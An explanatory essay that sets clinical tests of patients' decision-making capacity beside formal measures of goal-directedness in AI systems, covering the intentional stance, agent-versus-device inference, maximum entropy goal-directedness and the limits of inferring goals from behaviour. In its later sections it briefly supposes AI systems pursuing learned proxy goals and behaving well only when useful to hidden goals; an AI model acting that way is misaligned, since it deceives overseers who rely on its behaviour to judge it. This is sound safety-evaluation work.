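# What medical assessments of decision-making capacity teach about testing AI agency

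## How doctors assess the capacity to make a decision

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself, such that others must respect the choice. The concept is used in medicine and law, and it developed alongside the doctrine of informed consent. Before treating a patient, a doctor has to disclose the relevant facts, and the patient has to be capable of deciding and free to choose. Doctors don't assess this capability in most adults, but dementia, psychosis, a stroke or a high fever can leave a person unable to weigh up an operation. A doctor, or sometimes a judge, must then determine whether the patient can make that decision. If she lacks capacity, someone else decides for her; otherwise, she may refuse even treatment that would save her life.

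Machine-learning researchers have proposed behavioural tests of whether an AI system pursues goals, and some writers would base a legal status for AI on such abilities. Doctors and courts have spent decades testing how people understand, reason and choose, and have changed people's legal standing based on the results. Their experience is a natural place to learn how such tests succeed and fail.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, clinicians and lawyers developed the concept largely without philosophers. The practical aim was to avoid two errors: failing to protect people who cannot decide for themselves, and stopping people who can from directing their own lives. Philosophical theories of autonomy were too abstract to guide a bedside test, and so demanding that many ordinary decisions would fail them. Whether a decision made with capacity is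 also autonomous remains an open question.

Lawyers and doctors also use the word "competence". Some reserve it for a court's ruling and use "capacity" for a clinician's opinion, but usage varies between countries, and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum treats the two as interchangeable in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007). *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), an earlier article by Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, states that formally only a court can determine competence. In practice doctors make the determination, and it generally stands unless somebody challenges it in court. Appelbaum observes that sending every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring hospitals and courts to a halt.

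In the law of capacity, a functional test is one in which the assessor looks at what a person can do in making a decision, rather than at their diagnosis or the choice they make. The phrase "functional capacity" can mislead, because health professionals also use it for physical abilities. In a functional capacity evaluation, a therapist has an injured worker lift, carry, bend and grip to judge whether they are fit for a job. Cardiologists and anaesthetists use the phrase for exercise tolerance, meaning how much exertion the heart and lungs can sustain, which they measure on a treadmill or estimate by asking whether the patient can climb a flight or two of stairs.

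### Diagnosis, outcome and function

Appelbaum opens with the case of a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She declines, saying she has lived long enough and would rather die whole. An internist who has known her for 15 years has noticed her growing more confused over the past year and thinks she now seems depressed. Whether she may refuse depends on the kind of test her doctors apply.

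A status test would make her capacity depend on a category she belongs to, such as a diagnosis. Legislators use categories freely where speed and simplicity matter. With a voting age, for example, officials don't have to examine anyone's grasp of politics. Under a crude status test for medical decisions, the word "dementia" in this woman's notes would be enough for doctors to set her refusal aside. For a long time, people with mental illnesses and cognitive impairments were assumed to lack capacity because of their condition, and many lost a wide range of freedoms as a result.

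The figures Appelbaum collects are strong evidence against judging capacity by diagnosis. About half of patients in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one element of competence, as do 20 to 25% of patients admitted with depression. More than half of people with mild-to-moderate dementia may have some impairment, but incompetence is universal only in severe dementia. A rule that disqualified everyone with either schizophrenia or depression would therefore disqualify roughly half of these schizophrenia patients and at least three quarters of the depressed ones even though they had no impairment.

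Under an outcome test, patients have capacity only if a sensible person would make the same choice. Doctors used to apply this test in effect, by assuming incapacity whenever a patient rejected treatment they thought beneficial. Appelbaum's patient would fail, since she will probably die without the operation. But a right to refuse treatment is worth little if it lapses whenever the doctor disagrees. A choice can also be unusual without being evidence of incapacity. For example, some people decline blood transfusions on religious grounds, and a dialysis patient with no prospect of a transplant may prefer death to a life she finds unbearable.

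Charles Culver and Bernard Gert think assessments of capacity should still take some account of the outcome of a patient's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of a patient with severe depression that no other treatment has relieved. The patient refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of a deep fear of it, despite having once consented to it and benefited. The patient's reasoning is coherent, since this person would rather die than undergo the procedure and acts accordingly. Culver and Gert would still find the patient incompetent, based on how most reasonable people would judge the choice. The case is a real difficulty for anyone who looks only at how a patient reasons, but their solution seems worse than the problem. Reasonable people don't agree on how much suffering makes it sensible to stop dialysis, and a patient with unusual values needs protection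 from the majority's opinion on that question.

In the 1990s the Law Commission, the official body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, considered these approaches. It rejected the status test as unfair and stigmatising, rejected the outcome test for penalising individuality, and recommended a functional test. Parliament adopted one in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Section 1 forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. In its explanatory notes, the government describes the test in section 3 as "functional", meaning that it concerns the decision-making process itself.

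In England and Wales, a finding of incapacity still requires a disorder, but a disorder alone is not enough. Under section 2, a person lacks capacity only if the inability to decide results from "impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain". That definition excludes an adult who cannot decide for some other reason, such as pressure from a relative. The same section bars anyone from inferring incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition.

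### The four abilities

Grisso and Appelbaum list four abilities that a person needs to make a decision, and nearly all later writers accept the list at least as a minimum. Understanding means grasping the facts that bear on the decision. Appreciation means recognizing that those facts apply to oneself. Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences and using that comparison to choose. Expressing a choice means communicating a decision to others by any means. The table pairs each ability with a question a doctor might ask the patient, adapted from Appelbaum, and with the nearest wording in section 3 of the Act. Under that section, a person is unable to make the decision if they cannot do one or more of the things it lists.

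| Ability | Question for the patient | Nearest wording in section 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Can you tell me, in your own words, what the doctor told you about your illness and the treatment? | "to understand the information relevant to the decision"; "to retain that information" |
| Appreciation | What do you yourself believe is wrong with you, and what will happen if you go untreated? | No separate wording |
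| Reasoning | Why is the option you chose better than the other one? | "to use or weigh that information" |
| Expressing a choice | Have you decided, and what is your decision? | "to communicate his decision" |

The statute closely matches the American list, but it lists retention separately, whereas the American list treats it as part of understanding. Under the statute, a person who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide, provided they retain it long enough to do so. Before concluding that someone cannot understand, assessors must explain the information in a way that suits the person, using simple language or pictures if necessary. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding.

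Appreciation is the ability that people most easily confuse with understanding, and a second amputation case shows the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases it on a case published in 1984. An elderly woman with dementia has gangrene in her feet. Her surgeons want to amputate and believe she is in real danger of dying if they do not. She can repeat all of this, yet she seems confused and disoriented, and she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She knows what the surgeons think but does not believe anything serious is wrong with her. On the usual view she may lack the capacity to refuse, although a doctor who tested only her understanding of the facts would pass her.

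This woman and Appelbaum's patient both refuse an amputation and show signs of cognitive decline, so a status test or an outcome test would treat them alike. But Appelbaum's patient speaks of dying and seems to accept that her refusal will lead to her death, while this woman expects to recover. They arrive at their choices differently, and only a functional test gives a doctor a reason to look for that difference.

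Disbelief alone does not show that a patient lacks capacity. A Christian Scientist may fully understand her diagnosis and maintain that only prayer can heal her. Clinicians have to distinguish this kind of disagreement, which is rooted in doctrine or culture, from disbelief caused by losing touch with reality. Some theorists think appreciation requires more than belief, and that patients should also be able to imagine how each possible future would feel and use that in making the decision. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people predict their own future feelings poorly, so a test that required this ability would fail much of the healthy population. Theorists treat that as sufficient reason to reject a standard, because under any acceptable account of capacity, most ordinary adults must count as capable most of the time.

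The English statute does not list appreciation separately, but it fits most naturally under "use or weigh". A woman who does not believe that her feet are diseased can hardly use that fact in deciding about them. The phrase also covers people who believe the facts but cannot act on them. *Problems of Control*, an article on alcohol dependence and anorexia, describes a court's finding that a woman with anorexia lacked capacity because an obsessive fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts". The Act's official code of practice also uses anorexia as an example of a condition in which someone may understand the consequences of not eating but still be unable to decide.

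Reasoning is the vaguest of the four, probably on purpose. Writers mention being consistent, drawing conclusions from premises, and weighing risks against benefits, but they rarely specify how well a patient must do these things, since a strict standard would again disqualify too many people. The doctor judges how the patient reached the choice, and patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable.

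A patient may lack capacity because they cannot express a choice. In its explanatory notes, the government calls this a residual category that will affect few people, mainly some of those with locked-in syndrome, who can probably understand, retain and use information but may have no way of conveying a decision. The category does not apply to a patient who can blink for yes or no. Patients who can speak may also have trouble expressing a choice. If a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them to change their choice frequently, this may indicate a lack of capacity.

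### An assessment, step by step

Every assessment starts from the presumption of capacity, the rule that others must treat an adult as able to decide until somebody shows otherwise. The burden of proof falls on whoever doubts the person's capacity. In English proceedings the standard is the balance of probabilities, which means showing that incapacity is more likely than not. Because of the presumption, most patients never face an explicit test. That protects them from intrusion, but it also leads doctors to overlook some patients who lack capacity. In a study of 302 medical inpatients that Appelbaum cites, the researchers estimated that as many as 48% were incompetent to consent to treatment. The clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of these.

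The internist's worry about the confusion and mood of the woman with the ulcerated foot is reason enough to look more closely, though her refusal alone would not be. The doctor first makes sure that she has been told about her condition, the nature and purpose of the amputation, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including no treatment. Otherwise, she might seem unable to understand something that nobody had told her. Appelbaum advises the assessor either to disclose this information or to have the treating physician go through it again with the assessor present.

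The conditions of the interview matter too. Fever, lack of oxygen or sedation may be impairing the patient's thinking, and a doctor can often correct these. If she is frightened, a relative or adviser she trusts may help her concentrate. In Appelbaum's sequence, much of this comes after a first unfavourable result, to try to restore her capacity before anyone else decides for her. English law requires help earlier, because under section 1 of the Act nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help have failed. The government's notes on that section give the examples of a comfortable setting and an expert who can help the person express their views.

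The doctor then asks her to describe the problem with her foot in her own words and to explain what she thinks will happen without surgery, how she reached her decision, and why she prefers it to the operation. Family members and nurses may be able to describe what they have seen. If she does badly, the doctor should, where possible, evaluate her again at another time before finding that she lacks capacity, because mental states fluctuate and the finding would deprive her of a right.

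Appelbaum says this patient's doctors should consider her competent if she can communicate her decision, understands her condition, appreciates that she is likely to die and can weigh the options. Because her life is at stake, he would want her to perform relatively well on these abilities, and he suggests a psychiatric consultation. Her depression and possible early dementia are reasons for caution, but they do not by themselves rule out a competent refusal.

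He also suggests a structured instrument for a case like hers. The most widely used is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. Appelbaum reports receiving fees from sales of its manual, forms and training tape. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* reviews the field and lists 22 articles that used the MacCAT-T, more than any other measure. It is a semi-structured interview that takes 15 to 20 minutes and requires a trained examiner. The format and scoring rules are fixed, but the interview usually covers the patient's own illness and the treatment on offer. Some researchers use a standard invented case instead.

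The interviewer describes the patient's disorder, including the diagnosis and symptoms, and then the proposed treatment with its benefits and risks. The patient paraphrases what she has heard, and the interviewer rates her understanding on three items. The interviewer then rates her appreciation on two items: whether she acknowledges that the information applies to her, and whether she recognises that the treatment might help. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* lists four items for reasoning: whether she identifies consequences of the treatment, compares the alternatives, anticipates effects on her everyday life, and makes a final choice that follows from her own explanation. Last, she has to state her choice clearly.

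Each item earns 2 points for an adequate answer, 1 for a partial one and 0 for an inadequate one, so the scales run from 0 to 6 for understanding, 0 to 4 for appreciation, 0 to 8 for reasoning and 0 to 2 for expressing a choice. In the first published trial, *The MacCAT-T* (1997), researchers gave the interview to 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and to 40 matched people in the community without mental illness. The patients did significantly worse as a group on understanding and reasoning, but many of them performed as well as the comparison group, as one would expect if the interview measures something other than the diagnosis.

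The manual contains no total score and no pass mark. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that other researchers have proposed cut-offs, but none comes with the instrument. The scales are better kept apart because a total could hide a failure on one of them. A patient with full marks for understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice, but none for appreciation, would score 16 out of 20, which looks like a comfortable pass even though she might not believe she is ill. Arithmetic also cannot settle how much ability is enough. In Appelbaum's view, the required level should reflect a society's judgement about how to balance a patient's freedom against protection from a bad decision, and the examiner has to combine the scores with everything else known about the case.

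A recent study suggests what would happen if hospitals treated the scores as an exam. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026) interviewed 56 patients from two German university hospitals by telephone. The patients had already received information and given their consent, and were about to start treatment. On average they scored 3.33 out of 6 for understanding, 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning and 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation, and the lowest understanding score was 0. According to the interviewers' notes, many patients were unsure whether their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned the option of treatment purely to relieve symptoms. Sommerlatte and colleagues decline to call any of them incapable on this basis. The same low score for understanding could equally result from a weak ability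 to understand, a poor explanation or a week of very bad news.

### What a finding of incapacity changes

When a doctor concludes that a patient lacks capacity, someone else must decide. In the United States, according to Appelbaum, doctors first turn to any advance directive, a document in which the patient earlier recorded her wishes or named a person to decide for her. Without one, they usually turn to the family, and many states set the order, generally the spouse, then adult children, parents, siblings and other relatives. In an emergency, a doctor may give appropriate care on the presumption that a reasonable person would have agreed to it. A doctor who mistakenly finds that a patient has capacity and relies on her consent may face a claim for treating without consent, because an incompetent patient's consent is invalid.

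In English law, section 5 of the Act protects carers and doctors from liability for an act of care by treating them as if the person had been capable and had consented. To be protected, they must take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and reasonably believe both that the person does and that the act is in the person's best interests. This protection does not excuse negligence or override a valid advance decision to refuse treatment. Restraint is lawful only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and only in proportion to that harm. Depriving the person of liberty requires further authority.

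Under section 4, a person's best interests depend on more than the doctor's opinion. The decision-maker must consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, and must encourage them to take part as far as practicable. The decision-maker must also take account of the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and of the beliefs and values that would have influenced their own decision. Where practicable, the decision-maker must consult the people who care for the person.

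The woman who expects her feet to heal may lose the final say over the amputation, but her wishes still count. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost the understanding and reasoning needed to pursue them. She argues that carers should, within reason, help these patients pursue what they value rather than fall back on an old directive. A surrogate's power to consent to an operation also does not oblige anyone to force it on a patient who resists. Treatment may fail without the patient's cooperation, and if her illness is chronic, doctors who coerce her can lose the trust they will need the next time she requires care.

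## Formal definitions of goal-directedness in artificial agents

A doctor assessing a patient assumes that there is someone to make decisions, and asks how well that person can make them. Researchers studying a computer program first have to ask whether it pursues anything at all. Most formal work on this question starts from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

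### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what an object will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the object's materials. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designers intended. Almost anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will further its goals based on those beliefs. This works on people nearly all the time, and it also works on clams, chess computers and, in a limited sense, a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable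 in this way. Any such system qualifies "whatever its innards", in the words of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

One objection is that everything would then count as having goals, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replies that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't improve our predictions, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, attributing goals lets us make predictions that we often have no other practical way of making. A mathematical version of this idea has to specify what goal-based predictions are compared against.

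### Goal-seekers against mechanisms

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg set goal-seeking explanations against mechanical ones. Their method takes as input a record of what a system perceived and did, a set of "device" models, a set of "agent" models, and a prior weight for each model. A device is a rule that leads directly from what the system has perceived and done so far to its next action. An agent is a goal together with a habit of pursuing it: it usually takes one of the best actions for that goal and occasionally takes some other action. The observer calculates how probable the recorded actions would have been under each model. Let D be the weighted average of these probabilities over all devices, and A the same average over all agents. If the observer starts from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

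P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The output is the probability, for this observer, that the system is an agent. A falling stone is classed as a device because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is classed as an agent, since its mechanical description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is borderline because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

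Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a toy environment of squares and walls, by moving a triangle along various paths among four coloured balloons. The device models based each move only on the square in front of the triangle and its last move. Each agent model had a balloon as its goal. The table shows how surprising each path was under the two kinds of model, measured as the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

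| Path of the triangle | Surprise under devices | Surprise under agents | Better explained as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
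| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92% probable) |

For the direct run, the gap of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds for the clumsy detour are nearly 100,000 to 1, because it is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. So the result measures the observer's confidence that a goal is present, and only weakly indicates how well the system pursues it.

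The path that changes direction is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals along the way. If agents must keep to one goal, the surprise rises to 92.14, well above the figure for devices, and the same triangle would be classified as a device.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find two faults in this approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal cannot shorten it. And a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe looks like an excellent agent for stopping water if judged only by its behaviour. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses an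 action in each situation. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Three times out of four it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it and choosing left gives 30%. The experimenter then moves the cheese so it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese starts going left, while a clockwork mouse built to turn right keeps turning right.

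The input is a set of experiments like this one. The experimenter changes how one part of the situation works, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes in response. Two more interventions help to identify what the mouse is after:

- The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to getting the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, it valued its position only as a means.
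- The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting even to the location of the cheese, its earlier adaptations were for the sake of the consequences.

Formally, a variable V is a decision aimed at a variable W if the policy behind V meets two conditions. It must still respond to changes in how W comes about after the experimenter removes all of W's further effects, and it must stop responding once the experimenter removes V's own effects. The output is a diagram showing who makes each decision and what the decision is aimed at, so a system either counts as an agent or does not. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally and that the experimenter can alter each part of the situation at will and in a way the agent can respond to. Such alterations are feasible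 in a simulation but much harder elsewhere.

Under this definition, a finished product may not be an agent even if the process that created it is. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat already on the wall does not adapt, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are similar. Once developers freeze the learned policy, it will not adapt if its actions have new consequences, so the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. However, the definition is less useful to a regulator who can examine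 only the trained system.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The inputs are a causal model of the situation with the decisions marked, the system's policy or a sample of its behaviour, and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For every level of success that is attainable, the researcher constructs the most random policy that reaches that level. Using the most random one (hence "maximum entropy") avoids building in assumptions beyond the goal and the degree of competence. For a single choice, these predicted policies have the form

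m(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

With β at zero, the predicted policy is to choose at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. Negative values describe a system that tends towards the worst action. The score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln m(action) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions, and the average runs over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes. With several decisions, the terms for each are added together, and β acts on a version of expected utility that includes later choices. The unit is the nat, the equivalent of the bit for natural logarithms.

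Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 90% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction is a policy that also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, with β = ln 3. Its average log probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. A random guess averages ln 0.5 = −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.368 nats. A mouse that flips a coin scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of 80%, where the score is 0.19.

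The score can be read as the amount of evidence for a goal over pure chance, and longer tasks can provide more evidence. Ten independent choices at 90% would score 3.7, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

The score also depends on which goal the researcher tests. Applying the definition to four mice and three goals gives these results, in nats:

| What the mouse does | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: avoid the cheese | Goal: end up on the left |
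| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The cheese is on the left half the time, so the 90% mouse goes left half the time, and assuming that it wants to be on the left predicts its moves no better than chance. The columns for getting and avoiding cheese are identical because a mouse that reliably misses the cheese is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident as one that reliably gets it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. They also prove that the score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect.

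A researcher who does not know an agent's goal can search a class of utility functions and report the highest goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a gridworld with a cliff, enlarging the target area in steps and using the best policy for each size. The score for the official goal of reaching the target fell as the target grew, because reaching a large target is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The highest score across all utility functions based on the agent's location stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like determined pursuit of those squares alone.

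If the class of candidate goals includes goals about the system's own actions, the search is useless, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. This is the same problem as Dennett's lectern. A system can also score low while strongly pursuing a goal that nobody thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as missing evidence, not as proof that the system has no goal.

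### The argument that nobody can measure it objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this dependence on the observer's choices goes all the way down. Their argument comes to roughly this:

1. To measure how far a system is directed at a goal, one must first specify the goal, and there is no general way to decide how finely.
2. The result also depends on how one models the agent and its environment, and the models that are simple enough to compute leave out too much.
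3. Examining the system's internals does not help, because different systems can realise the same goal in different ways, and because what a goal is depends partly on the outside world.
4. The philosophy that justifies the measures, Dennett's, allows several equally valid interpretations of the same behaviour.
5. So a score describes how well a model fits a system. It does not reveal an objective property of the system.

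It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour exactly what its goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. In general, a goal with n conditions is hard to distinguish from one with the same n conditions plus one more. The problem is worse still because any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, an old result about inferring rewards that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

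Rajcic and Søgaard object that random wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit when the grid contains no cheese, or when a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. But MEG is zero for every behaviour in both cases, which seems right because behaviour could not provide any evidence there. They concede that such technical problems are easy to address. Their example with two mice raises a more serious problem. If the mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the analyst has to assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

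The thermostat further supports the claim that the model matters. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, and Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent unless the model includes its designers. Under MEG, it would get the maximum score for keeping the room at the set temperature if each action it took was the single best one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), another mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, keeps thermostats within the study of agency even if the sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important.

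The claim about internals responds to work such as Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which looks for signs of goal-directedness in a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow and is still, in effect, looking for cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a second classifier, which could not tell the tasks apart better than chance. This is weak evidence because raw weights are difficult to classify, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the failure may lie with the classifier.

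### What behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could infer about a system under generous assumptions. They assume that the observer knows what the system is maximising, and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its usual environment and always chooses what it believes is best.

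In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In ordinary patients, A worked 40% of the time and B 60%. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients on a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of ordinary patients have. In ordinary patients with that blood pressure, A worked half the time and B always worked. These results suggest that the system will recommend B, but Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match all of them and favour different treatments. In one model, A works for 20% of the patients on the second drug and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The models can differ because unobserved factors, such as a patient's fitness, may influence both blood pressure and recovery, and the second drug removes their influence on blood pressure. Nobody can tell from the system's past behaviour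 which model guides it, and therefore which treatment it will recommend.

They prove exactly when the data suffice to exclude a choice. In this example, the observer can rule out A only if

P(that blood pressure and success, with B) + P(that blood pressure and failure, with A) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed the share of patients who have that blood pressure. So the observer can exclude a treatment in this way only if the new condition held for more than half of the original patients.

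If the observer knows that something about the environment has changed but not how, the system's behaviour rules nothing out. It also cannot settle whether the system regards its decisions as fair, meaning that a person would have fared the same had they belonged to a different group. Behaviour does place some limits on what the system could believe about the harm it causes.

Uncertainty about a system's goal makes its behaviour harder to predict. The system may have learned to pursue a proxy that correlated with the intended goal during training. An observer who can assume nothing about how the two are related cannot predict what the system will do in new environments. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues assume that when the official marker indicates health, the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The observer can then predict the system's behaviour within some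 limits, though these are looser than when the goal is known.

### Measuring relative to a stated model

One reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is to accept that the measurement is relative and still measure. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame, but they do not conclude that measurement is pointless. The frame must specify where the system ends, what makes it the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and what counts as adapting. They recall Niels Bohr's example of a held stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, relative to the objectives under consideration. Two researchers who agree on the goal, the variables and the environment will calculate the same number.

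Dennett took much the same view of the original idea, the intentional stance. People are free to adopt it or not, but how well it then works is "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market particle by particle. If they never think in terms of beliefs and desires, they miss the real pattern that countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords all count as ordering 500 shares.

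Dennett also partly answers the problem of specifying goals. The mechanism inside a thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its "beliefs" are barely about temperature. If an engineer gives it a camera to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel, fewer and fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one is left. Similarly, a theorem by Bellot and colleagues shows that observing a competent system in several environments narrows the range of models that could be guiding it. In both cases, some ambiguity can remain in principle.

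Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject reference frames because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of the system. That reason seems unconvincing, since speed also depends on a reference frame and physicists measure it without difficulty. How much this dependence matters varies with the purpose. An engineer who wants to know which of two versions of a program pursues a stated goal more consistently can use MEG as it is. Someone who asks whether the program has goals at all must also defend the choice of goal and variables, which the formula does not justify. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

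### Newer definitions

Several recent proposals are not based on behaviour alone. Kagan and colleagues offer a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency, based on how a system processes information. Some systems react without memory, like a simple on/off thermostat, while others have memory but follow fixed rules. Only systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity could be agents. Kagan and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, therefore exclude systems that cannot adapt.

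In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's moves with the best possible ones, then decode from its internal activity where it represents itself and the goal as being. A move that looks like a mistake may make sense if the agent has either location wrong. They doubt that behaviour alone is enough evidence for two reasons. First, a system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by scoring systems relative to their abilities. Second, a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it.

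*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) defines an ideal agent by a balance between curiosity and empowerment (roughly, the power to influence what happens), rather than by a goal the researcher chooses. A system's degree of agency then depends on how far its reward function is from that ideal, once both are in a standard form.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test by Chiappetta and Mahari, the proposal most similar in format to a hospital assessment. They based the test on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Assessors rate a system's purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. On the scale for purpose, 0 means purely reactive behaviour and 4 means self-directed agency sustained across contexts. Assessors also check whether the system keeps to its goal when instructions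 are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect it. The ratings correspond to levels used as thresholds for managing risk.

Researchers have not settled on any of these definitions. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness are not enough to define agency. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, says that "goal" and "belief" still need precise definitions. Until then, it suggests tracking agency by the difficulty of the tasks that a system completes about half the time, which doesn't require defining a goal.

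## Experiments that score goal-directedness in language models

MEG gives a low score both to a system that lacks a goal and to one that lacks the skill to achieve it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two cases in large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal someone gave it. They first measure a model's abilities, then check whether it uses them fully when a larger task requires them.

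### A score relative to ability

The formula compares three average results on the same task:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

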